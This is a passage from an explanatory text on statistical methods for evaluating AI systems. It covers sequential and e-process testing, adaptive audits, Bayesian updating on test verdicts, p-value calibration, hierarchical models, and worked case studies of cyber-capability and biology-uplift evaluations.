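The usual explanation involves a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each item, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. She can change the size of her bets and leave whenever she likes, but she can't borrow. If the null hypothesis is true, she will leave with no more than $1 on average. Her chance of reaching $20 is then at most 5%, because if it were higher, she could plan to leave at $20 and would average more than $1. If she does reach $20, either she was quite lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

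Wald's likelihood ratio is the simplest example. At a true rate of 2%, the average multiplier per scenario is 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 0.939, which is exactly 1 before rounding, so the bet is fair, and at lower rates the gambler loses on average. The ratio is therefore an e-process for the hypothesis that the rate is 2% or less, and three violations within the first 21 scenarios raise it above 20. To clear the assistant, the tester needs a second bet, against the hypothesis that the rate is 8% or more. Its value is multiplied by 1.065 for each clean scenario and by 0.25 for each violation. For a 10% miss rate it has to reach 10, which takes 37 clean scenarios in a row.

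These limits are barely stricter than Wald's, but the e-process misses more often than the fixed design if the tester looks at it only at the end. After 100 scenarios, the tester would need 7 violations to flag the assistant instead of 5, and the miss rate would be 30% instead of 9%.

The gambler's bet sizes also have to suit the assistant's true violation rate. If that rate is 4%, a gambler who sizes her bets for 8% will tend to lose money, even though 4% is above the acceptable limit. She can instead base each bet on the violations so far, or divide her first dollar among several bets. Both are legitimate as long as she places each bet before seeing the result that decides it.

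The next table compares the four designs for the office assistant. The interim looks follow the two-round rule from the previous section.

| Design | What the tester fixes in advance | Average scenarios at 2% / 8% | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed round | Number of scenarios, threshold | 100 / 100 | 5.1% / 9.0% |
| Interim look after 100, at most 200 | Number and timing of looks, limits at each | 114 / 127 | 1.1% / 6.1% |
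| Wald's test | Two rates, two error rates | 61 / 54 | 3.1% / 9.9% |
| Two e-processes | Both null hypotheses, a method of betting | About 64 / 56 | At most 5% / 10%, even if the tester breaks off early |

### Audits that follow the trail

E-processes, unlike the other designs, also let the tester choose each case based on the results of earlier ones. A tester who finds that the assistant misbehaves with impatient suppliers, for example, can try more impatient suppliers. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues designed a procedure for such audits, which may examine only 10 to 50 cases.

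An audit like this can't estimate average performance, because the auditor deliberately picks hard cases. It can test whether the system has a *failure mode*, which the paper defines as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all use and on which performance is below a set threshold. The auditor tests two opposed null hypotheses:

- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. If the auditor's winnings against it reach 20, the system has failed.
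- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will have found a failure mode by the end of a set budget of cases, and will stay on it from then on. If the winnings against this hypothesis reach 20, the system has passed.

At most one of the two hypotheses can be true, so the auditor can test both at the 5% level without a correction. But a pass means only that this auditor, with this strategy, did not find a failure. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that if the auditor always homes in on a failure mode when one exists, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, and a pass then certifies that the system has no failure mode of the stated size. They also prove that no valid method can usefully test for a pass before the budget is used up, since an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find a failure with the next case.

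Their first experiment used 448 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They simulated systems whose accuracy was at least 85% in biology and physics but lower in chemistry, and ran each method 100 times with up to 250 questions. The best method retrained a small model after every answer to predict where the system was weak. It adjusted its bets as it learned, and it divided its stake among different starting points so that an unlucky early search did not lose all of it. It found failures more often than methods with a sampling plan fixed in advance, which frequently passed systems that had a failure mode. When the simulated system had no failure mode, no method reported one, and all of them passed the system at high rates.

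The second experiment audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories. With the threshold at 83%, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without prior information about which they were, and it again did best among the methods without inside knowledge.

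Zhou, Vossler and colleagues report that an audit can reach a rigorous conclusion from as few as 20 observations. In the first experiment, an "oracle" auditor needed 15 to 25 observations, but it already knew where the failure was. Auditors that had to search needed more. A pass also takes more than 20 observations, because the main experiments set the budget at 40 cases. For the office assistant, 20 scenarios might be enough to confirm a well-founded suspicion, but they would not show that there is nothing to find.

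### What sequential testing saves

Several 2026 papers apply sequential methods to ordinary benchmarks, where the aim is usually a precise score or a ranking. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that the savings depend on how difficult the case is and that early stopping is reliable only under a valid sequential rule. The reported savings also depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

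*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, reports the largest reductions in testing. It presents software that stops testing once a 97% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is less than 5 percentage points wide, or has almost stopped narrowing. Toby Pilditch completed nine planned evaluations of about 200 items with ten runs each, then checked where the software would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

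Ten runs per item is a generous baseline because, as the second section showed, reruns often add little. In the three evaluations with pass-or-fail scoring, the software would have skipped 59% to 84% of trials. In the three with continuous scores, it would have stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before trying every item once. Pilditch also found in a simulation that nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He says explicitly that the method guarantees a narrow interval, but not that the interval will contain the true value as often as it should.

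His software applies a more cautious rule when the measured rate falls below 1%, because a rare but important event may not have occurred yet. For the office assistant, this safeguard would help only if the tester measures the rate of violations. If the tester measures the rate of clean scenarios instead, it will be near 100% and the safeguard will never switch on. Even when the tester measures violations, a rate of 2% is above the default limit, so the safeguard would stay off.

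*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes, so its intervals stay valid however often the tester checks them. A small language model guesses the result for each unmarked item, and the method prioritizes marking items where the guess is likely to be wrong. To reach an interval 5 points wide on three large benchmarks, *CELEUS* needed 3,156 to 5,840 marked answers, 54% to 62% fewer than a plain e-process. Cer-Eval, an earlier method that adapted to the data without protecting against repeated checks, produced intervals that missed the true value 16.1% of the time in a simulated test, although its stated rate was 5%.

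*CELEUS* reduces the marking needed for continuous monitoring, but a tester who doesn't need to monitor would need even fewer marked answers with a sample size fixed in advance. By the usual formula, about 1,540 randomly chosen items are enough for a 95% interval 5 points wide, whatever the score. Even a cruder interval that avoids the normal approximation needs only about 2,950. *CELEUS* also saves only on marking, because the system under test still has to answer every item in the pool. It would therefore help less with the office assistant, where running each scenario is a large part of the cost, than with tests marked by human experts.

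Sequential methods save the most runs when the models differ widely. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. After two complete runs, its method had established which model was better in 41 of the 45 pairs, using 67% fewer runs than the best competing method. In 9 of 20 runs, the ranking from the single run differed from the ranking over all 20, and every reversal involved the same three closely matched models. These conclusions apply only to the problems in the benchmark. They also assume independent runs, and Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds do not make runs independent if they share a cache or if the provider's servers were in the same unusual state.

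Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always help. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the records of earlier models to predict which questions would be most informative about a new one. On some of their synthetic datasets, random selection did better than the more adaptive rules. The interval narrows more slowly when the predictions are poor or the method samples some questions too rarely. A tester without good records from similar systems can reasonably sample at random.

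### Does a Bayesian need a stopping rule?

Pilditch defends early stopping on the grounds that the reason for stopping is irrelevant once the data are in, a view many Bayesian statisticians accept. This follows from the *likelihood principle*, which holds that everything the data can show about an unknown rate is contained in the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data at each possible rate. James Berger and Robert Wolpert defended the likelihood principle in a 1988 book.

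Suppose the office assistant breaks the rule 4 times in 100 scenarios, with the fourth violation in the last one. The tester wants to show that the true rate is below 8%. If the plan was to run 100 scenarios, the p-value is the probability of 4 or fewer violations in 100 at a rate of 8%, which is 9.0%. If the plan was to stop at the fourth violation, the p-value is the probability of needing at least 100 scenarios to reach four violations at that rate, which is 3.9%. The same transcripts therefore give a significant result only under the second plan. The likelihood ratio between 8% and 2% is 0.59 under both plans.

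Bayesians find it absurd that the tester's private intentions should affect what the transcripts show. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains why the stopping rule doesn't change the Bayes factor, the general form of the likelihood ratio. The rule may make some results much more likely, but it does so by the same factor under both hypotheses, so it cancels out. Frequentists judge a method by how often it errs over repeated use, and they reply that a method that stops at favourable moments will err more often, whatever the transcripts show.

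In 2014, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tried to settle by simulation whether optional stopping distorts posterior odds. De Heide and Grünwald (2020) describe and repeat his experiment in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*. Rouder generated 20,000 data sets with no effect and 20,000 with an effect, drawing each effect's size from the prior distribution. He stopped sampling when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or after 25 observations. He then compared data sets that had the same posterior odds. Among those with odds of 3.5 to 1 for no effect, for example, data sets without an effect were about 3.5 times as common as data sets with one, so the odds were accurate despite the optional stopping.

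De Heide and Grünwald accept this result but question how widely it applies. Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that he used in the analysis, so his odds were right on average over that prior. Most people who use Bayesian methods choose a standard prior for convenience, without believing that true effects follow it. De Heide and Grünwald therefore apply a stricter check of whether, in effect, the odds remain trustworthy when the true values do not come from the prior. With optional stopping, the default priors they examined fail this check, except for a special type used for quantities such as the unknown variance of the data. Rouder's own check is undefined for some other default priors.

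Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a method to "handle" optional stopping. An earlier version of the paper, de Heide and Grünwald (2017), *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (the published title has "can be" instead of "is"), distinguishes three meanings. The first is that the posterior odds stay calibrated, as in Rouder's check. The second is that the calculation gives the same answer whatever the stopping rule was. The third is that the method keeps its false-alarm rate when the null hypothesis is true. A method can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

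The third meaning matters most to someone who worries that a tester will keep going until they get the result they want. Suppose the assistant's true rate is exactly 2%, and the tester's prior is spread smoothly over all possible rates. A tester who continues until the posterior probability of a rate above 2% exceeds 97.5% is certain to get there eventually. The usual Bayesian answer is that a smooth prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly 2%, so a tester who considers that rate plausible should give it some. This works because the Bayes factor against a rate of exactly 2% is then an e-process, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if that rate is true. The protection requires a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1. Some convenient default priors are improper, and with those a tester may again be able to guarantee the conclusion in advance.

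Bayesians and frequentists largely agree when the tester compares just two rates, as in Wald's test. The likelihood ratio comparing a rate of 8% with one of 2% is both a Bayes factor and an e-process, so a Bayesian can interpret it at any time and a frequentist can be sure that it rarely reaches 20 for an acceptable assistant. They disagree when the tester considers wider ranges of rates, where the prior starts to matter.

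How much a stopping rule matters depends on who will use the result. If the company alone decides and has a prior based on many earlier assistants, it can stop when it likes and act on its posterior probability. A regulator or customer may not share that prior and will want to know how often the method clears an assistant with a true rate of 8%. The tester can't tell them without a stopping rule or an e-process, so even a Bayesian testing for other people has good reason to put the rule in the plan.

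## How much one round should change a conclusion

A decision rule determines what the company does after a round, but not how likely the verdict is to be right. If the tester flags the office assistant, the probability that it breaks the rule being tested too often depends on how common unacceptable assistants were to begin with, and on how much more often the tester flags them than acceptable ones. A manager would need to consider both before concluding that the flagged assistant is almost certainly unacceptable.

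### Updating on a verdict

The company expects one assistant in five to be unacceptable, so the tester starts with a 20% probability that this assistant's violation rate is 8% and an 80% probability that it is 2%. The prior odds that the assistant is unacceptable are therefore 0.25. The tester runs one round of 100 scenarios and flags the assistant if it commits 5 or more violations. This rule flags 91.0% of unacceptable assistants and 5.1% of acceptable ones.

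1. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.910/0.051, or about 17.9.
2. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 17.9, or about 4.5.
3. The posterior probability is 4.5/(1 + 4.5), or about 82%.

For a clear round, the likelihood ratio is 0.090/0.949, or 0.095. The posterior odds fall to 0.024, and the probability that the assistant is unacceptable falls to about 2.3%.

In the same calculation with 1,000 assistants, about 200 are unacceptable, and the tester flags 182 of them. The tester also flags about 41 of the 800 acceptable ones. Of the 223 flagged assistants, 182 (82%) are unacceptable.

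The test flags 5% of acceptable assistants, which is its false-alarm rate, but 18% of the assistants it flags are acceptable. People often confuse these two figures. The false-alarm rate depends only on the test, while the share of flagged assistants that are acceptable also depends on the prior. If only one assistant in 50 were unacceptable, about 73% of the assistants flagged by the same test would be acceptable.

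### What the count adds

The tester knows the number of violations as well as the verdict. In Wald's test, each violation multiplied the likelihood ratio by 4 and each clean scenario multiplied it by 0.939. The same multipliers give the likelihood ratio for any number of violations in a round of 100 scenarios.

| Violations in 100 | Verdict | Likelihood ratio (8% against 2%) | Posterior probability that the rate is 8% |
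|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | 0.002 | 0.05% |
| 2 | Clear | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 4 | Clear | 0.6 | 13% |
| 5 | Flagged | 2.5 | 39% |
| 6 | Flagged | 10.8 | 73% |
| 7 | Flagged | 46 | 92% |
| 8 | Flagged | 196 | 98% |

An assistant with exactly 5 violations is still more likely to be acceptable than not, even though 5 is enough to flag it. A flag covers every count from 5 upwards, and higher counts are much stronger evidence that an assistant is unacceptable. About 70% of the flags on acceptable assistants come from a count of exactly 5, compared with about 10% for unacceptable assistants, whose counts are usually higher. Someone who knows only that an assistant was flagged should therefore put the probability that it is unacceptable at 82%, but should lower that to 39% on learning that the count was 5.

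*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* makes the same distinction for hypothesis tests. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds before the data exist of a correct rejection against a mistaken one are the test's power divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 17.9 here. Once the data are in, the Bayes factor replaces that figure. A tester who uses the rule's error rates to measure the strength of one result will overstate the evidence when the result barely crosses the threshold for a flag and understate it when the result crosses by a wide margin.

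The report should therefore give the count next to the verdict. The company should still hold the assistant back at 5 violations, because it set the threshold knowing that a miss is far worse than a false alarm. But a director deciding how urgently to call in the developer should know that the probability is 39%.

Likelihood ratios from independent rounds multiply, so the order of the rounds makes no difference. If a second round of fresh scenarios also produces 5 violations, the combined ratio is 2.5 × 2.5, or about 6.4, and the posterior rises to 62%. If the second round produces 2 violations, the combined ratio is 0.08 and the posterior falls to 2%.

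These ratios all assume that counts follow the binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than this distribution predicts, especially for agents. On a set of competition mathematics problems and a set of tool-use tasks, a statistical model that allowed for the extra variation fitted the results much better.

Extra variation between rounds weakens the evidence from a single round. Suppose conditions vary so that an acceptable assistant breaks the rule 1% of the time in half of all rounds and 3% in the other half, while an unacceptable one breaks it 4% of the time in half and 12% in the other half. The average rates are still 2% and 8%, but the likelihood ratio for 7 violations falls from 46 to about 4.8, and the posterior from 92% to 54%. A tester whose past rounds varied more than the binomial formula predicts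 should not use the ratios in the table unchanged.

### Expecting to be persuaded

Before the round, the tester can work out how often each verdict will occur. The probability of a flag is 0.2 × 0.910 + 0.8 × 0.051, or 22.3%, so the probability of a clear round is 77.7%. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is

0.223 × 82% + 0.777 × 2.3% = 20%

which is the prior again. This holds for any test and any prior. The probability of a result, multiplied by the posterior after that result, is the probability that the result occurs and the assistant is unacceptable. Adding this up over all possible results gives the probability that the assistant is unacceptable, which is where the tester started.

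Suppose the manager puts the risk at 20% but is sure that the test will reassure her. A clear round is the more likely outcome, and it would lower her estimate by about 18 percentage points. But a flag would raise it by about 62 points, and the two changes cancel when she weights each by its probability. If she is certain that the round will be clear, she already believes that the risk is about 2%. In general, anyone who expects the next round to shift their estimate in a particular direction on average should adjust it now.

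A critic of the company can't consistently treat every flag as alarming while dismissing every clear round as a sign that the assistant behaved well only during the test. Her estimate before a round must equal the average of the estimates she might hold after it, weighted by their probability, so if clear rounds can't lower her estimate, flags can't raise it. For the same reason, an enthusiast who explains away every flag can't take reassurance from clear rounds.

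The tester can check past work by comparing the average prior with the average posterior over many assistants. The two should be close. If almost every evaluation left the tester more worried than before, either the priors were too low or the likelihood ratios were too high.

Testing is still useful, because the average posterior stays at 20% only across both kinds of assistant. After one round, the posterior will average about 75% if this assistant's true rate is 8%, and about 6% if it is 2%.

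### How little a p-value of 0.05 shows

Many evaluations report a p-value without a likelihood ratio. Suppose the tester compares the assistant before and after an update and finds a difference with a p-value of exactly 0.05. It is tempting to conclude that there is only a 5% chance that nothing changed. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, show that this reading can be completely misleading. They also give a formula for the strongest evidence that a p-value can usually provide:

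largest Bayes factor against "no change" = 1/(−e × p × ln p)

Here e is about 2.718, ln is the natural logarithm, and p has to be below 1/e, or about 0.37.

One way to derive the formula starts from the distribution of p-values. If nothing changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the probability density at 0.05 is 1. If something did change, small p-values are more common. A simple model for that case is the density a × p^(a − 1), where a is between 0 and 1 and a smaller a puts more p-values close to zero. The tester then sets a to −1/ln p, the value that maximizes the density at the observed p-value. That maximum density is the bound above.

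| p-value | Largest Bayes factor | Posterior from a 50% prior, at most | Posterior from a 20% prior, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 98% | 93% |

After a p-value of 0.05, someone who began undecided should still see at least a 29% chance that nothing changed. Under the narrower assumption that the possible effects follow a bell curve, *Understanding Bayes* (2016) calculates that the result can favor a change by at most 2.1 to 1, which raises that minimum chance to about 32%.

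The bound has exceptions. *Lower Bounds on Bayes Factors for Point Null Hypotheses*, the documentation for a program that calculates the bound, describes it as an approximation that holds over wide classes of priors. A tester who names a single exact rate as the rival hypothesis can exceed it. For instance, 5 violations in 100 have a p-value of 0.051 against a rate of 2%. The likelihood ratio is 2.5 if the rival rate is 8%, but 5.1 if the tester picks 5% as the rival after seeing the count. Even 5.1, the highest ratio any rival rate could give for this count, is not strong evidence.

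This helps explain why findings with p-values just under 0.05 so rarely held up in the psychology replications described earlier. A result that barely reached significance should not have convinced anyone who started out doubtful.

### What zero violations show

An assistant that breaks the rule at a true rate of p will get through all 100 scenarios without a violation with probability (1 − p)^100. At a rate of 1% this is 37%, so a clean round would not be enough to show that the company's assistant never breaks the rule.

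To find the highest rate that remains plausible, the tester sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, where n is the number of clean scenarios, and solves for p. The answer is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and it is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 100 clean scenarios, the tester can rule out rates above about 3%, but with the 36 that end Wald's test, only rates above about 8%. To show that the assistant breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 requests, the tester would need about 3,000 clean scenarios, all independent and all resembling real requests.

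The strength of the evidence from a clean round depends on which violation rates are being compared. Zero violations in 100 trials are about 550 times as probable at a rate of 2% as at 8%, but only 2.5 times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%.

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, show how a single pass can miss rare failures. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests that it should refuse. When the model always chose the most likely token, it refused 98 of them. The researchers then generated 50 answers to each request with random sampling, as in ordinary use, and estimated a refusal rate for each request.

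The method starts with two numbers for each request, both set to 0.5. Every refusal adds 1 to the first number, and every other answer adds 1 to the second. The two numbers define a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how probable each possible refusal rate is. After 50 answers per request, the most probable number of requests the model would refuse more than 95% of the time was 94, four fewer than the single pass had suggested. There was at least one request that the model almost never refused.

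The estimates were much more cautious with ten answers per request, because even if the model refuses a request ten times out of ten, the probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95% is only about 70%. After 50 refusals out of 50, that probability is about 98%.

The starting numbers are a prior, and with so few failures they affect the answer. Starting at 0.5 and 0.5 reflects a weak expectation that the model refuses a request either nearly always or nearly never. With this prior, an office assistant with no violations in 100 scenarios has a 95% upper limit of 1.9% on its violation rate. Starting at 1 and 1, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives a limit of 2.9%, close to the 3% given by the rule of three. A report that gives such a limit has to state the prior.

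### Combining a new score with past ones

So far the tester has compared hypotheses. Past rounds also help when the aim is to estimate a score, as it often is. Suppose the tester also rates each version of the assistant for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The true scores of past versions centre on 70, with a standard deviation of 2. A round with a new version gives 64, with a standard error of 3.

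The best estimate for the new version lies between 64 and 70. If both distributions are normal, each number gets a weight in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

revised estimate = 70 + [2²/(2² + 3²)] × (64 − 70) = 70 − 0.31 × 6 = 68.2

The round gets 31% of the weight because its noise is larger than the usual difference between versions. The revised estimate has a standard error of about 1.7, which is lower than the round's alone. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls an extreme score towards the centre. Across many new versions that score 64, as this one did, the true scores would average 68.2.

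A more precise round would count for more. With a standard error of 1, the revised estimate would be 65.2. The estimate also depends on how much the true scores of past versions varied. If they had a standard deviation of 5, the estimate would be 65.6 even with the noisier round.

The spread in the formula has to be the spread of the true scores. Past measured scores vary more than true scores because each includes measurement error. With a true standard deviation of 2 and a standard error of 3, measured scores have a standard deviation of √(4 + 9), or about 3.6. A tester who put 3.6 into the formula would shrink the estimate too little.

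Shrinkage also depends on the new version being similar to the old ones. If the developer has replaced the underlying model, the past scores may not predict its performance well, and pulling 64 up to 68 could hide a real decline. The tester should then widen the spread or start again without the past scores.

### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a general tool, *HiBayES*, on this idea. It uses a *hierarchical model*, in which repeated attempts are nested within items, items within subject areas, and subject areas within an overall ability. The model estimates all the levels at once, so a low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another, and more so when the second test has few items. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. The model also estimates the true spread between areas from the data, so the tester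 does not have to supply it.

Methods that work with few results are most needed for tests of agents. According to AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so testers often have few results. Luettgau and colleagues recommend their method for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each, where the usual formulas become unreliable.

Their first example has far more data than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimates were 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A simple average across all answers would be about 78%, because most of the items test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two estimates.

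Luettgau and colleagues also report that ordinary error bars were much narrower than their intervals and might mislead readers, but they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for these counts are about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as theirs. With thousands of items, the estimates hardly shrink, so this example can't show the benefit of shrinkage.

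*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. It compares four methods and adds its models to the HiBayES software. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models estimated how much extra reasoning effort helped. Their estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the best-known alternative that accounts for the nesting, which resamples whole groups of results. Stable estimates are useful but not necessarily accurate, because a model that pulls every estimate towards a common centre will produce more stable estimates even if that centre is wrong.

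Luettgau and colleagues prefer to use probabilities rather than single scores to judge whether a system has crossed a threshold. In their example, a test score above 25% counts as a concern, and they ask whether 24.9% is really harmless if 25.1% is risky. With 1,000 items and no strong prior, these scores correspond to probabilities of about 47% and 53% that the true score is above the threshold, which makes it clear how similar the two results are. The company still has to decide which probability is high enough to act on, so there will still be close calls.

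They treat two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule needs caution because an interval can be wide simply because the tester collected little data. If one system passes 5 of 10 items and another passes 600 of 1,000, the first interval runs from about 23% to 77% and contains the second, yet the systems could still differ by more than 30 percentage points. To show equivalence, the tester has to show that the difference between the systems is small, for instance with an interval for the difference that stays within 5 points of zero.

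*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which presents a Bayesian method for scoring language models, counts two models as different only when their intervals do not overlap. For 95% intervals of equal width, this corresponds to a p-value threshold of about 0.006. This strict rule prevents many false claims, but testers who follow it will miss real differences that a direct comparison would find.

### Two checkpoints of one model

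In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

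The success rate doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one is better at this task. If both had the same success rate, a gap at least this large would arise more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37).

A Bayes factor leads to a similar view. One hypothesis is that both checkpoints share a single success rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The other is that each checkpoint has its own rate, with the same distribution. The probability of getting exactly 3 and 6 successes is 0.0071 under the first hypothesis and 0.0083 under the second. The Bayes factor for different rates is therefore about 1.2, which would raise someone's confidence that the rates differ from 50% to 54%.

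This prior puts much of its weight on pairs of rates that fit the results badly, including pairs in which the newer checkpoint is worse. If the rival hypothesis is that the newer checkpoint is better, the Bayes factor is about 2.1. A comparison of exact rates also favours a difference only slightly. The best-fitting pair, 30% and 60%, makes the results about 2.5 times as probable as the best-fitting shared rate, 45%. Comparing the same pair with the evenly spread shared rate would give a ratio of about 9.4, but that comparison favours the separate rates because only they are fitted to the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

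AISI also had evidence from a second network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had never completed. AISI does not state how many times the earlier checkpoint tried. If it also tried ten times, the Bayes factor in favor of the newer checkpoint being better is about 3.1 on this network and, if the results on the two networks are independent, about 6.6 on both together. This is moderate support for an improvement.

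The same results are much stronger evidence about capability. The newer checkpoint's three successes on "Cooling Tower" establish that it can complete the task under AISI's conditions. Even so, AISI warns against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The trial matters for safety because its tasks together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, although it used harmless materials. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without guidance. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading language models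 of the time, without their usual safety filters.

The pre-registered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no significant benefit (p = 0.759).

Too few people finished to conclude that the models did not help. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

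Likelihood ratios show how strongly the result counts against each possible effect. Given nine successes in total, a split of four with the models and five without is about 1.4 times as probable if the models made no difference as if they raised the odds of success by 42%. The ratio is about 2.4 for a doubling of the odds and 6 for a tripling. Someone who thought a tripling and no effect equally likely should now put the tripling at about 14%, but someone who expected a modest benefit has hardly any reason to change their mind.

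The same data contradict the forecasts made before the trial. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted, on average, that 12% of participants would finish without language models and 27% with them. If the true rate with language models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. A single trial can show that a task is far harder than expected even if it provides little information about the size of an effect.

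Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis they had not planned. They combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, language models multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

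This analysis uses more of the data than the main outcome does. It suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that an average benefit above 2.6-fold is unlikely. But Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing that the planned analysis had little power, and its interval does not rule out zero benefit. Three of their other models gave broadly similar combined estimates, so the result is less likely to depend on one modelling choice. It is best used as a prediction to test in a new registered trial.

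The most favourable result came from the cell culture task, in which participants had to keep cells alive and growing. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025. By the formula of Sellke and colleagues, these p-values correspond to Bayes factors of at most about 2.2 and 4.0. Hong and colleagues also tested three other tasks and did not correct for the number of tests, so the best of the four results deserves less weight than it would if it had been the only one.

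The researchers changed their plan several times. For example, they lowered the standard for success in the virus task after the trial had ended, because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. They did so before learning who had used language models, so they could not have picked the new standard to favour either group. The results describe beginners using models from mid-2025, so they are weaker evidence about later models or more practised users.

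### When the prior is a guess

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the inputs are often guesses, so the precise-looking probability that comes out is a guess too. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a prior gives researchers another way to influence the result. They reply that others can criticize a stated prior, and that evaluators usually know something from earlier models and the difficulty of the test. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before testing, to check whether the prior predicts anything absurd.

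A prior can be wrong even when it is stated openly, though openness lets others find the error. For example, if the company's figure of one unacceptable assistant in five comes from finding 4 of the last 20 unacceptable, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The tester can account for this uncertainty by repeating the calculation over a range of priors.

| Violations in 100 | Posterior from a 5% prior | From a 20% prior | From a 50% prior |
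|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3% | 12% |
| 4 | 3% | 13% | 37% |
| 5 | 12% | 39% | 72% |
| 7 | 71% | 92% | 98% |

The posterior after 5 violations ranges from 12% to 72% across the three priors, so nobody should quote 39% as if it were a measurement. The decision depends much less on the prior. If a false alarm costs $20,000 and a miss costs $400,000, holding the assistant back is cheaper whenever the probability that it is unacceptable exceeds about 4.8%. Under all three priors, the company should then release it at 2 or fewer violations and hold it back at 5 or more. The choice of prior changes the decision only at 3 or 4 violations.

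The likelihoods need the same treatment, and testers forget them more easily. The calculation assumes that an unacceptable assistant breaks the rule 8% of the time, which gives a posterior of 39% after 5 violations with a 20% prior. If the rate is 6%, the posterior rises to 54%. If it is 12%, the posterior falls to 7%, because 5 violations would be surprisingly few for an unacceptable assistant. A tester who is unsure of the rate can spread the probability over several values. With 6%, 8% and 12% equally likely, the posterior is 38%.

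The tester chooses the range of priors and could pick one that makes the conclusion look firm, so the plan should state the range before the first round. Trying a range of priors also can't reveal a mistake that every version of the calculation shares, such as violations the judge missed.

It is possible to avoid priors, but judgement is still needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a statistics package for AI evaluation. The paper takes a frequentist approach but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends counts in favour of Bayesian methods. It describes the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods as less important than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty.

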